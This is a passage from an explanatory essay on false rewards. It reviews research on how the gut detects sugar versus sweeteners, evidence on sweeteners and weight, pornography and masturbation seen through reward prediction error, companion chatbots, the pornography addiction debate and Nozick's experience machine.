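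The effect may begin quickly. Scientific American's *Sensing Sweets Without Taste* reports that sweet-blind mice preferred sugar water within about ten minutes. They had no preference in the first tests, so the ten-minute figure probably refers to a later stage of the experiment.

In the 2008 experiment, sugar raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of the sweet-blind mice, but sucralose did not. In normal mice both raised it, and sugar raised it no more than sucralose did. By that measure, sucralose was as rewarding as sugar to normal mice, but dopamine release had failed to predict the choices of the rats that preferred saccharin to cocaine.

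Scientific American also notes that the mice were hungry and thirsty, which may have made them more responsive to sugar. Hunger does affect how flies respond to sugar. Diep's *Sensing Calories Without Taste* describes flies that cannot taste sugar and at first show no preference for it, but start to choose sugar water after 15 hours without food.

### The check in the gut

Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, avoided this problem by using mice that were not thirsty and could eat whenever they liked. Nine normal mice chose between a glucose solution, about as sugary as cola, and the sweetener acesulfame K, at strengths that mice find equally attractive. At first they drank from both bottles at similar rates. Within 24 hours their preference had shifted strongly toward the sugar, and by 48 hours they drank almost nothing else. Twelve mice that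 could not taste sweetness also switched to sugar.

The researchers then found that glucose in the upper intestine activates cells that have a protein called SGLT1, which carries glucose out of the gut. The signal travels up the vagus nerve, which connects the gut and other organs to the brain, and reaches a group of neurons in the brain stem. These neurons responded just as strongly when glucose entered the stomach without touching the tongue. Acesulfame K did not activate them, and cutting the vagus nerve stopped them from responding to glucose in the intestine. Fernandes and colleagues found that sugar also affects dopamine neurons in the midbrain through a branch of the vagus.

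To test whether the brain-stem neurons were necessary, Tan and colleagues silenced them in six mice. These mice still preferred sugar or sweetener to water, so they could still taste sweetness. But when given both sweet drinks for two days, they drank as much sweetener as sugar.

The formula for prediction error can account for these results if the gut's signal counts as a second reward. Suppose a sweet taste is worth 1, glucose in the gut is worth another 1 a few minutes later, and γ is 1. A normal mouse at first values each bottle at 1 for its taste. Each drink of sugar then brings an unexpected second reward, so δ is positive and the value of the sugar bottle rises towards 2. The sweetener brings no second reward, so the value of its bottle stays at 1.

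| Mouse | Value of sugar after learning | Value of sweetener after learning | What the mice did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 | Switched to sugar |
| Sweet-blind | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | Switched to sugar |
| Brain-stem neurons silenced | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | Drank both equally |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why this check is partial. It raises the value of sugar without lowering the value of the sweetener, so a mouse that can get only sweetener or water has no reason to give up the sweetener.

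Animals learn to avoid a new flavour if they fall ill minutes or even hours after tasting it (Carter, 2025). A sweetener doesn't make the animal ill, so it doesn't trigger this aversion.

Researchers still disagree about parts of the sugar pathway. Tan and colleagues found that fewer than 1 per cent of the vagal neurons that responded to glucose also responded to acesulfame K. But in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* (2022), Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues recorded from the whole vagus nerve and found that sweeteners, like most sugars, activated it within seconds. The two results may be compatible, because sweeteners could act on different fibres from sugar. Buchanan's group also found that the gut cells signal sugar with glutamate and sweetener with a different chemical messenger, and that the preference for sugar depends on glutamate.

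The vagus may not be the only route. The review *Learning of food preferences* cites several studies in which animals still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after surgeons cut the nerve below the diaphragm.

### Why two checks are harder to fake

An animal's gut can help detect when a sweet taste comes without sugar, because the gut's glucose sensor is separate from the tongue's sweet receptor. Suppose one chemical in a hundred activates the sweet receptor and one in a hundred activates the glucose sensor. If the two properties are unrelated, only one in ten thousand will do both.

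The second check, in the gut, is useful only if it is independent of the tongue's. Some of the gut cells that Buchanan and colleagues studied contain T1R3, half of the tongue's sweet receptor, and sucralose activates the vagus nerve through it. If the gut had no other way to detect sugar, most chemicals that taste sweet would probably pass both checks. But the gut also has a glucose sensor, SGLT1. Blocking it stopped the nerve's response to sugar but not to sucralose, so the second check depends on this sensor to distinguish the two.

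The second check also helps because it comes later, when the food is closer to supplying energy. Tan and colleagues suggest that a gut sensor ensures the signal comes only once sugar has reached the place where the body can absorb it. But by then the animal has already swallowed the food, and it has to learn which taste or bottle the signal goes with. In Tan's experiment, this took a day or two.

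But glucose in the gut is only a proxy for energy, so the check can accept a sugar that provides no energy and miss one that does. De Araujo and colleagues attributed the preference of their sweet-blind mice to calories, but their comparison was with sucralose, which contains neither calories nor glucose, so it couldn't show which mattered. Tan and colleagues separated the two with a modified form of glucose that SGLT1 carries but the body can't use for energy. Five mice came to prefer it to acesulfame K, much as other mice had come to prefer real glucose. Fructose, which does contain calories, did not activate the glucose-sensing neurons or create a preference.

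The gut seems to have checks for other nutrients too. In *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*, mice at first preferred a sweetener to a fatty liquid, but by 48 hours they drank almost only the fatty liquid.

Researchers can also produce the second signal artificially. Tan and colleagues gave eight mice a gene that made the sugar-sensing neurons in the brain stem respond to a drug, then put the drug in whichever of two sweetened drinks, cherry or grape, the mice liked less. The share they drank from that bottle rose from 18 to 61 per cent, although the other drink was still sweeter. The share hardly changed in mice without the gene. *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* mentions a similar result with light, in which mice preferred sucralose to sugar only if a laser stimulated their dopamine neurons when they drank the sucralose.

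Tan and colleagues propose using this knowledge to make sweeteners that activate both the tongue's receptor and the gut's sensor. They point out that artificial sweeteners have barely reduced people's sugar consumption, and think the missing gut signal may explain why. A sweetener that activated both would imitate sugar more closely. It would probably be harder to find than an ordinary sweetener, but their modified glucose shows that a molecule can activate the gut's sensor without supplying energy.

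### Whether sweeteners make people eat more

Charles Zuker, who led Tan's research, believes that people have essentially the same glucose-sensing pathway, according to HHMI, the medical institute that employs him. Buchanan and colleagues found a little direct evidence for this when gut tissue they grew from one human donor released glutamate in response to sugar but not sucralose. But the 2026 review *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* points out that the animal experiments don't show that these mechanisms determine what children choose to eat.

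People also seldom drink under the conditions of Tan's experiment. Someone who has a diet cola with a sandwich soon has glucose in the gut from the bread, and it isn't clear that the brain could tell whether the glucose came from the bread or the cola. If it can't, the glucose from the bread might strengthen the person's liking for the sweetener.

A common worry is that sweeteners leave people hungry, so they eat more later. Chakravartti, Jann and colleagues (2025), in *Non-caloric sweetener effects on brain appetite regulation*, gave 75 young adults water, a drink with 75 grams of sugar, and an equally sweet drink with sucralose, on separate days. People reported more hunger after sucralose than after sugar, which isn't surprising, since the sugar contained about 300 calories. But they reported no more hunger after sucralose than after water, which is the better comparison for testing whether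 sucralose itself causes hunger. Blood flow in part of the hypothalamus, which tends to rise with hunger, was higher after sucralose than after either of the other drinks, so sucralose may have had some effect that people didn't notice.

*Acute and Prolonged Effects of Sweeteners and Sweetness Enhancers* (Andersen, Kjølbæk and colleagues, 2026) also measured how much people ate. Two hours after breakfast, 26 adults with overweight or obesity drank either water or a drink with sweetener equivalent to 50 grams of sugar. They later ate as much pizza as they wanted, and ate similar amounts after either drink. They felt less desire for something sweet after the sweetened drink than after water. Only 16 people completed all three test days, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference in eating.

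Longer trials are more useful for judging effects on weight. *Effects of Non-Nutritive Sweeteners and Sweet Taste Exposure on Weight Management* (Čad, Appleton and colleagues, 2026) reviews three large European projects. Their main trials compared the following diets.

| Trial | Adults | Comparison | Length of diet | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWEET | 341 | Including or avoiding sweeteners | 12 months, the first 2 on a low-energy diet | −7.2 kg with sweeteners, −5.6 kg without |
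| SWITCH | 493 | Sweetened drinks or water | 52 weeks | −7.5 kg with sweetened drinks, −6.1 kg with water |
| Sweet Tooth | 180 | Low, regular or high sweetness | 6 months | No difference between groups |

In SWEET, people who avoided sweeteners could still eat some sugar, and those who used sweeteners cut their sugar intake about twice as much. That larger cut probably explains at least part of the difference in weight, although the groups did not differ significantly in body fat. In the trial's main report, *Effect of sweeteners and sweetness enhancers on weight management*, Pang, Kjølbæk, Bastings and colleagues (2025) conclude that sweeteners in a healthy diet help people keep weight off. In SWITCH, the advantage over water was statistically significant but slightly below the 1.5 kilograms the researchers had set in advance as large enough to matter.

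Sweet Tooth tested whether a sweeter diet makes people want more sweet food. The high-sweetness group got 40 to 45 per cent of their energy from sweet-tasting foods, and the low-sweetness group 10 to 15 per cent. After six months, the groups liked sweetness equally and ate similar amounts at a buffet breakfast. In SWEET, the people who avoided sweeteners came to like sweet foods more.

Industry ties are a reason to be cautious about this evidence. One of the review's authors works for Cargill, which sells sweeteners. *Sweet tooth*, an entry in the Dutch trial register Onderzoek met Mensen, lists the International Sweeteners Association and the American Beverage Association among the trial's funders. The nutritionist Marion Nestle (2026) also drew attention to the trial's funding in *Industry-funded study of the week*. Industry money doesn't make the results wrong, but independent groups should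 repeat the trial. The results of SWEET, which was part of a European Union research programme, also don't support the idea that sweeteners increase the liking for sweet food.

The World Health Organization's *Use of non-sugar sweeteners* (2023) advises against using sweeteners to control weight or prevent disease. The recommendation is conditional, rests on low-certainty evidence and does not apply to people who already have diabetes. In trials that mostly lasted three months or less, people who used sweeteners ate less sugar and weighed slightly less. But the benefit appeared only in comparison with sugar, not with water, and a few trials of 6 to 18 months did not suggest any effect on weight. Studies that followed people for years without assigning their diets linked sweeteners to obesity, type 2 diabetes, heart disease and early death.

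The main criticism is that the second kind of study can reverse cause and effect. People who are gaining weight, or whose doctors have warned them about diabetes, have a good reason to switch to diet drinks. This possibility is one reason WHO made its recommendation conditional. When the guideline came out, NutritionInsight's *WHO advises against non-sugar sweeteners for weight control, experts flag scientific limitations* (2023) reported that some experts found the evidence insufficient. Andersen and colleagues note that a 2020 expert panel gave more weight to trials and recommended considering sweeteners as a way to reduce sugar.

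The WHO was right that losing a little weight for three months has little value if the weight comes back. The year-long results from SWEET and SWITCH partly address that objection, but the participants were adults trying to lose weight with a lot of support. So far, the trials suggest that people eat less when sweeteners replace sugar and about the same when sweeteners replace water. They give little reason to think sweeteners make adults eat more, but they can't rule out harm over decades or in children.

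A dieter may choose a diet cola because it tastes sweet without the calories. The sweetness doesn't serve its evolved function of guiding people to energy, but it serves the dieter's own aim, and the dieter can read on the label what is in the can. This works only while the person doesn't need the energy. Someone with diabetes whose blood sugar has fallen dangerously low needs real sugar, and a diet cola would not help, even though it tastes just as sweet.

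## Pornography and sex without reproduction

Someone watching pornography knows that the people on the screen are not in the room, but still finds it rewarding. Yampolskiy, crediting Tyler, calls this the "Pornography Problem" and treats it as the human version of the delusion box. He argues that evolution tied certain sights and sounds to intercourse, which is valuable because it can lead to children. When those sights appear on a screen, the reward system responds as if intercourse were taking place. Utility rises as the reward system measures it, but not as judged by an outside observer who cares about the real world.

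A machine's designer can be the outside observer, but it is harder to say who that would be for a man watching pornography. Natural selection doesn't observe anything, and the man hasn't mistaken the film for a partner. The argument also treats sex as one event with one signal to fake, but sex is a series of events, which pornography, masturbation and contraception interrupt at different points.

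### Where the chain breaks

Before conception, a person normally notices the cues of a willing partner, becomes aroused and has sex, usually with an orgasm for at least the man. A sperm may then fertilize an egg.

| | Cues | Arousal | Orgasm | Partner | Conception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography with masturbation | Imitated | Real | Real | Absent | Impossible |
| Masturbation alone | Imagined, or none | Real | Real | Absent | Impossible |
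| Sex with contraception | Real | Real | Real | Present | Very unlikely |
| Unprotected sex | Real | Real | Real | Present | Possible on some days |

Masturbation without pornography doesn't require a false image, so Yampolskiy's idea of a sensory illusion fits it badly. It is closer to the rat pressing a lever to stimulate its own brain, although here the stimulation reaches the brain through ordinary nerves in the skin. Contraception leaves sexual desire, sex and pleasure in place and prevents only reproduction.

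Pornography begins with a false cue. A sexual picture is more like the tone in Schultz's experiments than the juice, because it predicts a reward that usually comes later. If the tone keeps sounding and no juice follows, the prediction error δ is negative each time, and the monkey gradually stops responding. Sex with the people in a pornographic film never follows either, so the film should lose its attraction in the same way.

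Masturbation is probably a large part of why pornography keeps its appeal. Suppose an orgasm is worth 1 and the viewer has learned to expect one, so the picture's value V(s) is also 1. If nothing follows the picture, the prediction error is δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the picture's value falls. If the viewer masturbates to orgasm, δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the value stays the same. The formula has no term for whether a partner was present. On this account, the real orgasm keeps pornography attractive, whether or not the brain registers any imaginary intercourse.

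O'Donohue and Geer reported in 1985 that men's arousal declined more when they saw the same sexual images repeatedly than when the images varied. A website can supply new images for as long as someone keeps clicking, so it may take viewers longer to feel they have had enough. In *Quantifying Opponent Process Dynamics in Pornography Use and Masturbation*, a small group of people logged their sexual activity as it happened. Their longest session of masturbation without pornography lasted 30 minutes and their longest intercourse 90 minutes, but one session with pornography lasted 500 minutes. The group logged 162 sessions with pornography and only 13 acts of intercourse, so it had more chances to record a very long session with pornography. Most viewers stop much sooner. Way, Grubbs and Kraus (2026), in *The Landscape of Pornography Use by Men in the United States*, cite a study of male students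 in which 77 per cent said a typical session lasted less than half an hour.

### What sex is for besides conception

Sex with contraception is a counterfeit only if sexual pleasure was selected solely to produce children. People have a great deal of sex that could not produce a child. Wilcox and colleagues followed 221 women who were trying to conceive, and reported in 1995 that they conceived only from sex during the six days ending on the day of ovulation. Couples also have sex during pregnancy and after the menopause. But this doesn't prove that sex has another function, because a thing can have only one function and still rarely fulfil it. Most sperm, for example, never fertilise an egg.

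To show that sex has another function, we would need evidence that it helped our ancestors leave descendants in some other way. The usual candidate is bonding. Human children need years of care, and two parents who stay together can provide more of it. Prairie voles, small North American rodents that live in pairs, form a lasting preference for a partner after mating. Williams and colleagues found in 1994 that infusing the hormone oxytocin into a female vole's brain could produce this preference without mating, so a bond can also be triggered artificially.

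The evidence in people is weaker. Meltzer and colleagues (2017) asked 214 newly married couples to keep diaries for two weeks. Their sexual satisfaction stayed higher for about two days after they had sex, and those with a stronger "afterglow" were happier with their marriages several months later. But those couples may have had better marriages to begin with.

If bonding is one of the functions of sex, a couple using a condom receive a true signal about their bond and a false one about conception. If we judge sweetness by whether the food provides energy, we can judge sex by whether the couple grow closer. That would answer the objection that, because the bond evolved by helping children survive, the signal about it is false for a couple who never have any.

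Contraception doesn't always reduce fitness. Babies born very soon after a sibling face higher risks, so parents who space their births may raise more surviving children.

The body cannot detect that a condom has prevented conception. Fertilization happens hours or even days after sex, and neither partner feels it. A brain could not learn directly from an event it never senses, so selection could only favor brains that reward the earlier steps. This worked while those steps led to children often enough. The desire for children is the closest thing people have to a separate check on whether sex leads to reproduction. It works over years and can respond to what a couple know, so people who have happily used contraception for a decade may stop because they want a baby.

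Masturbation may have evolutionary benefits, so its reward may not be entirely false. Large male marine iguanas in the Galápagos often interrupt small males during mating. Wikelski and Bäurle showed in 1996 that small males ejaculate beforehand and keep the semen ready, so they can transfer it quickly when they get a chance to mate. Brindle and colleagues compared primate species in 2023 and found that male masturbation had evolved along with mating systems in which several males compete to fertilize the same female. It had also evolved along with higher rates of sexually transmitted infection, perhaps because it helps flush out the urethra. They found no clear explanation for masturbation in females. Comparisons between species can't show why a particular man masturbates, but they make it less safe to assume that the reward he feels evolved only to encourage intercourse.

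The body may also respond differently to orgasms with and without a partner. Brody and Krüger (2006) compared laboratory measurements of prolactin, a hormone that rises after orgasm, and found a much larger rise after intercourse than after masturbation. They took this as a sign that intercourse is more satisfying. The experiments were small, and prolactin may not cause satiety. Valente and colleagues reported in 2021 that changing prolactin levels in male mice did not change how long they waited before mating again. If prolactin does cause satiety, the difference could be an equivalent of the gut's check on sugar.

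### Beetles, butterflies and monkeys

In the wild, animals also respond sexually to things that aren't mates, sometimes more strongly than to real ones. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen studied what he called supernormal stimuli, artificial cues that draw a stronger response than the natural ones they imitate. Male grayling butterflies fly up to court passing females. Tinbergen and his colleagues dangled paper butterflies from fishing rods and found that males pursued dark ones more readily than ones in the female's natural brown. A preference for darker females could persist because no real female was as dark as the paper.

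Gwynne and Rentz (1983) found male jewel beetles (*Julodimorpha bakewelli*) climbing on to beer bottles by a roadside in Western Australia and trying to mate with them. The males of this large brown species fly in search of females, which cannot fly. Drivers had thrown out the bottles, which were short and brown, with rows of small bumps near the base that reflected light much as the beetle's pitted wing cases do. When the researchers put out four more bottles, two attracted males within half an hour. The beetles stayed until someone removed them, and one stayed even while ants bit his extended genitals. A wine bottle of a different brown, without the bumps, attracted none.

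The beetle responds to a fake at the first link in the chain, and nothing later corrects the mistake. He gains no offspring and may die. A man watching a pornographic film is in a much better position because he knows what it is and can turn it off. It isn't clear that pornography is supernormal in Tinbergen's sense. Few researchers have tested whether people respond more strongly to films than to a willing partner, and Gwynne and Rentz did not offer male beetles a bottle and a female side by side. Pornography most obviously exceeds nature in variety, since none of our ancestors could have seen hundreds of naked strangers in an evening.

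Monkeys will also give up juice to see some pictures. Deaner, Khera and Platt (2005) let thirsty male rhesus macaques choose between two targets by looking at them. One gave juice alone, and the other gave juice and a picture of another monkey. The researchers varied the amounts of juice to measure how much a picture was worth to the monkeys. The males accepted less juice to see the hindquarters of females or the faces of high-ranking monkeys, but needed extra juice to look at the faces of low-ranking monkeys.

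This resembles paying for pornography, but the high-ranking faces suggest another interpretation. A male macaque benefits from knowing which females are fertile and which monkeys might attack him, so Deaner and colleagues described the pictures as valuable social information. If looking is rewarding because it helps a monkey decide what to do next, the reward may stand for useful information rather than mating, and a picture can provide some of that information.

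### What brain scans show

A picture of something desirable can activate parts of the brain's reward system even when it isn't sexual. Kawabata and Zeki (2008), in *The Neural Correlates of Desire*, scanned 18 people while they rated 216 pictures as desirable, indifferent or undesirable. Activity in part of the orbitofrontal cortex was lowest for undesirable pictures and highest for desirable ones, whether they showed people, objects or events. A response to a picture of a cake can reflect desire for cake without the brain mistaking the picture for a real one. A response to a sexual image could likewise reflect desire for what it shows.

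Valerie Voon and colleagues (2014) looked for signs of addiction by scanning the brains of 19 men with compulsive sexual behaviour and 19 without it while they watched sexual and other videos. The compulsive group responded more strongly to explicit videos in three regions, including the ventral striatum, that also respond to drug cues in people with addictions. These men reported more desire than the others but did not report liking the videos more. This is the separation of "wanting" from "liking" that Berridge found in rats, although Voon's team relied on the men's own reports.

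Mateusz Gola and colleagues (2017) measured the brain's response to a cue for an erotic picture separately from its response to the picture. They scanned 28 men who had sought treatment for problematic pornography use and 24 who had not. The men saw one symbol when an erotic picture might follow and another when money might follow. The ventral striatum responded more strongly to the symbol for an erotic picture in the men who had sought treatment than in the others, but not to the symbol for money. The two groups responded similarly to the erotic pictures themselves. Liberg and colleagues (2022) used a related task with 23 patients and 20 other men. They also found that the patients behaved differently when they expected erotic pictures, and that this difference was linked to activity in the ventral striatum.

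Other results fit the idea of addiction less well. Prause and colleagues (2015) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 122 people. Those who had trouble controlling their viewing responded less to sexual images than the others did, whereas people addicted to drugs usually respond more to pictures of the drug. Markert and colleagues (2021) scanned the brains of 74 men from the general population. Sexual videos and the cues for them strongly activated the reward system, but its response was unrelated to how much pornography the men watched or whether it caused them problems. The response may differ only in people with severe problems.

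Most of these experiments compared small groups of men at a single time, so a man's brain might have responded strongly to cues before he ever watched pornography. The scanners also measured blood flow, which does not show how much dopamine the brain released. None of the experiments compared the response to pornography with the response to a partner, so they cannot show whether the brain responds to the two alike.

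### Whether pornography replaces partners

Calling pornography a substitute could mean that it replaces sex people would otherwise have, or that it fills a gap when they have no partner. It might also accompany an active sex life. Researchers ask much the same about masturbation. *Relationship between Solitary Masturbation and Sexual Satisfaction* calls the pattern compensatory when people masturbate more because sex with a partner is missing or unsatisfying, and complementary when people who have more sex with a partner also masturbate more.

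A simple survey can show whether people who watch more pornography have less sex, but not whether pornography replaces sex or makes up for a lack of it, because both would produce that pattern. Way and colleagues describe a study in which men's pornography use went with less frequent sex in heterosexual couples but more frequent sex in same-sex couples. If watching pornography simply used up a man's desire, it should have reduced sex in both. Disagreement between partners about pornography, or about how much sex they want, might explain the difference better.

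Some people with partners also watch pornography alone. *A Timely Exploratory Study of Young Adults’ Psychosexual Responses* looked at young adults who had used pornography in the past year, after Britain introduced age checks for online pornography in July 2025. Since the checks began, 43 per cent of the single people and 31 per cent of those in relationships had watched it alone and in secret at least once a week. Everyone in the study used pornography, so it can't show whether users have more or less sex than other people.

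In larger samples, people who use pornography are often more sexually active. *Impersonal Sex and Pornography* (2024) reports that in a national sample of American adults, those who used pornography more often were more likely to have had group sex. In *Trends in Frequency of Sexual Activity and Number of Sexual Partners* (2020), Ueda, Mercer and colleagues analysed surveys of Americans aged 18 to 44 from 2000 to 2018. Of the men who had used pornography in the past year, 10.4 per cent reported no sex in that time, compared with 15.3 per cent of other men. Among women, the figures were 4.6 and 13.5 per cent. Adjusted for age and survey year, the odds of having had no sex were half as high for men who used pornography as for men who did not (odds ratio 0.50), and about a quarter as high for women who used it as for women who did not (0.28).

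These figures are evidence against the idea that most users have given up partners for films. They don't show that pornography leads to more sex, because people with a stronger sex drive probably seek out both. The measure of pornography use is rather crude. The same national survey has traditionally asked whether people have seen an "X-rated movie". Way and colleagues report that in 2022, 43 per cent of men said yes to that question, but 65 per cent did to a broader one that mentioned websites and magazines.

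The pandemic offers a better test, because it made partners harder to reach. *Exploring the adult sexual wellbeing and behavior during the COVID-19 pandemic* reviewed 21 studies of how often people had sex, and 11 found a statistically significant fall. In the first months of Britain's lockdown, people in casual relationships or living apart from their partners reported less sex and more masturbation. *Longitudinal Assessment of Sexual Behavior and Relationship Quality* (Miall, Aveline and colleagues, 2025) compared what 2,098 British adults reported in the summer of 2020 and again the following spring. The odds that a person had masturbated in the previous four months rose by about half (an odds ratio of 1.53), while the odds of sex with a partner hardly changed (1.07). If masturbation had been replacing sex with partners, partnered sex should have fallen as masturbation rose. But restrictions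 were in force before both surveys, and their easing or tightening could have hidden an effect.

People who want more sex than they have masturbate more. *Masturbation Prevalence, Frequency, Reasons, and Associations with Partnered Sex* (2022) surveyed a representative sample of American adults. Men who wanted sex much more often than they had it were 4.40 times as likely to report a higher frequency of masturbation as men who were content with how often they had sex. For women the figure was 3.89. This fits the idea that people masturbate to make up for sex they aren't having, although a strong sex drive could again explain both the masturbation and the wish for more sex.

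Fischer and Træen (2022), in *A Seemingly Paradoxical Relationship Between Masturbation Frequency and Sexual Satisfaction*, surveyed 4,160 Norwegians aged 18 to 89. Their results suggested that masturbation tends to substitute for partnered sex in men and to add to it in women. Only 36 per cent of the people they contacted replied, and those willing to answer questions about masturbation may not be typical.

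Pornography could still replace sex more gradually, with couples continuing to have sex but enjoying it less. *Porn use and men's and women's sexual performance* (Sommet and Berent, 2023) surveyed over 100,000 young adults recruited through a popular French YouTube comedy channel, and surveyed some of them again one and two years later. The repeat surveys allow each person to be compared with themselves at another time, which removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as upbringing. The table shows how far each outcome changed, in standard deviations, when a person's pornography use rose by one standard deviation. A standard deviation measures how much people in the sample typically differ.

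| Outcome | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence as a sexual partner | −0.08 | +0.08 |
| Sexual functioning, such as arousal and orgasm | −0.10 | +0.07 |
| Satisfaction reported by the partner | −0.23 | −0.04 (no clear effect) |

The effects on people's own confidence and functioning are small. The effect on men's partners is larger, but it comes from a much smaller sample of 1,002 partners. The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. A man may turn to pornography because his sex life is getting worse, and comparing him with his earlier self doesn't rule this out. *Are pornography use motivations related to behaviors toward the romantic partner?* summarizes other research with a similar difference between men and women who watch alone. But Way and colleagues cite a study of over 3,500 men that found no link between how often they used pornography and their sexual satisfaction or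 erection problems.

Some people blame pornography for a wider decline in sex. *Adults are having less sex than ever*, from the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank that promotes marriage, reports that the share of adults under 65 having regular sex fell from 55 per cent in 1990 to 37 per cent in 2024. In *The Sex Recession*, the institute argues that phones, pornography and gaming have left young people with less time to meet one another, but it also quotes research that puts more weight on declines in relationships and drinking. Ueda and colleagues found that the share of men having no sex rose mostly among the unmarried, from 16 to 24 per cent, compared with a rise from 0.4 to 1.7 per cent among married men. That fits a shortage of relationships better than it fits married men replacing sex with pornography, although pornography could be one reason some men don't look for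 a relationship.

Current evidence suggests that people mostly use pornography and masturbate in addition to having sex or when they aren't having it. Researchers could test more directly whether pornography replaces sex by asking some participants, chosen at random, to give up pornography for several months and then counting how often they had sex.

### Artificial partners

Companion chatbots imitate conversation with a partner, much as pornography imitates the sight of one. About half the users of Replika, a companion app, say they have a romantic relationship with their chatbot, according to the 2026 review *Human 2.0?*. In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) accept that people can find a chatbot's replies supportive and feel connected to it. If that feeling evolved to maintain a bond with someone who will help in return, a chatbot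 imitates a bond that pornography leaves out.

Researchers still know little about whether chatbots replace human partners. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, another 2026 review, describes research on romantic chatbots as early and observational. *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults* comes closer than most studies to measuring substitution. It surveyed 843 users aged 18 to 29 on whether they thought the chatbot had displaced their offline social life. But it surveyed them only once, and a lonely person may not know whether he sees fewer friends because of the chatbot or took up the chatbot because he had few friends. The survey also covered social life in general, so it can't show whether chatbot users have fewer sexual partners.

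Longer studies have mostly measured loneliness. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* describes a randomized trial lasting several weeks in which heavy or emotionally expressive use of a chatbot was associated with more loneliness and more emotional reliance on it, while other kinds of use seemed to bring short-term relief. Lonelier people may have chosen to talk to the chatbot more, so even with randomization it is uncertain whether heavier use made people lonelier.

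### The dispute over addiction

The World Health Organization's manual of diseases, ICD-11, includes compulsive sexual behaviour disorder, which can cover pornography use. The diagnosis requires a persistent failure to control intense, repetitive sexual impulses, leading to repetitive behaviour that causes marked distress or seriously impairs a person's life. The WHO classes it as an impulse control disorder but puts gambling disorder among the addictive behaviours. Distress that comes entirely from moral disapproval is not enough for a diagnosis.

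The psychologist Joshua Grubbs has shown why that exclusion matters. In a 2019 review, he and his colleagues argued that many people who call themselves addicted to pornography are suffering from moral incongruence, a conflict between what they do and what they think is right. In the studies they pooled, this conflict was a better predictor of feeling addicted than how much pornography people used. A devout man who watches once a month may therefore feel more addicted than a man who watches every day and sees nothing wrong with it.

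Grubbs accepts that some people lose control of their pornography use. In a 2026 review, Way, Grubbs and colleagues write that people with problematic use often crave pornography, use it to cope with bad moods and neglect work or relationships. But they warn against diagnosing anyone by how often they watch, because many people watch a great deal without meeting the criteria.

Estimates of how common the problem is depend heavily on the test. On a scale for compulsive sexual behaviour disorder, 8.2 per cent of men in 42 countries scored above the clinical cut-off. On a short screening test for problematic pornography use, 28.9 per cent of men did, but that test is meant to find people who may have a problem, so the figure is not the share of men who are ill. In a representative survey of American internet users, 11 per cent of men reported at least some feelings of addiction.

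Moral conflict doesn't explain all the findings. For *Depressive Symptoms and Pornography Use* (2026), Engelhardt, Geppert and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 American adults five times between 2022 and 2024. In every survey, more frequent users of pornography had more symptoms of depression. The researchers adjusted for moral disapproval, according to PsyPost's *New research offers evidence of a long-term connection*. But depressed people may use pornography to feel better, and Engelhardt and colleagues say the causes need further study.

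The comparison with drugs is only partly convincing. In Redish's model, drugs cause a dopamine surge that expectation can't cancel. Pornography puts no chemical into the brain, so it has no obvious equivalent. Stopping also seems easier for most users. Fernandez and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 176 students who regularly used pornography to give it up for a week or carry on as usual. Overall, those who gave it up had no more craving or other withdrawal symptoms than the rest, though a week is short and few of the students had severe problems. But gambling involves no drug either, yet it can become addictive. The stronger responses to cues in Voon's and Gola's patients suggest that something similar may happen with pornography for a minority of users.

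A man who feels deeply guilty about watching pornography may need different help from one who can't stop, though some men will need both kinds. Treating a man as an addict because he feels guilty could make him more ashamed without changing his belief that watching is wrong. His pleasure may still be a false reward by his own standard, but that would be true even if he had complete control over his watching.

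## The experience machine and whether false reward is bad for the person

In *The Experience Machine*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) asked whether you would plug into a machine for life if it gave you experiences of your choice. Neuropsychologists would stimulate your brain so that you thought you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you were really floating in a tank. You would pick two years of experiences from a large library, live through them, then come out for a few minutes or hours to pick the next two years. People usually know when they are enjoying a fake, such as a film or a diet cola, but in the machine you would believe that everything was real. Everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would need you outside.

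Nozick expected most readers to refuse to enter the machine, and he used their refusal as an argument against hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. If hedonism is true and the machine gives more pleasure than ordinary life, then life in the machine is better for you. If we still think it isn't better, something besides how our lives feel must matter to us.

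Nozick gave three reasons for refusing. We want to do things, not just experience doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought that someone who had floated in a tank for years would be neither brave nor cowardly, neither kind nor cruel. He called plugging in "a kind of suicide". Finally, the machine limits us to a world that people have made, whereas many of us hope for contact with something deeper. He thought this explained why people argue so fiercely about psychoactive drugs, which some see as small experience machines and others as a way to a deeper reality.

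The second reason depends on how the machine works. If it scripts every decision, its user never gets a chance to be brave. But if it only supplies the surroundings, a user who runs into a simulated fire to save a child, believing both are real, seems as brave as anyone else. Nozick later wrote that people on the machine would apparently make no choices, so he probably had the scripted kind in mind.

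Nozick returned to the subject in 1989 with an example that doesn't involve a machine. A woman is proud of her art, her faithful husband and her loving children, but she never finds out that critics snigger behind her back, her husband has affairs and her children detest her. Few parents would wish this life on a child, however pleasant it felt. She enjoys these things because she believes they are true, and she wants them to actually be true. Nozick did not object to a short visit to the machine, which might be enjoyable or even teach you something.

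### The machine and the wire

The experience machine gives the brain false evidence, like an extreme form of pornography, whereas an electrode supplies only the feeling. Someone with an electrode in the right place might feel wonderful without believing that he had written a novel or made a friend, and he could know that the feeling came from a battery.

The experience machine deceives its user, but it at least gives him the experience of love, danger and success. A life spent on the wire would contain very little except the feeling it produces, though the wire can work without deceiving anyone.

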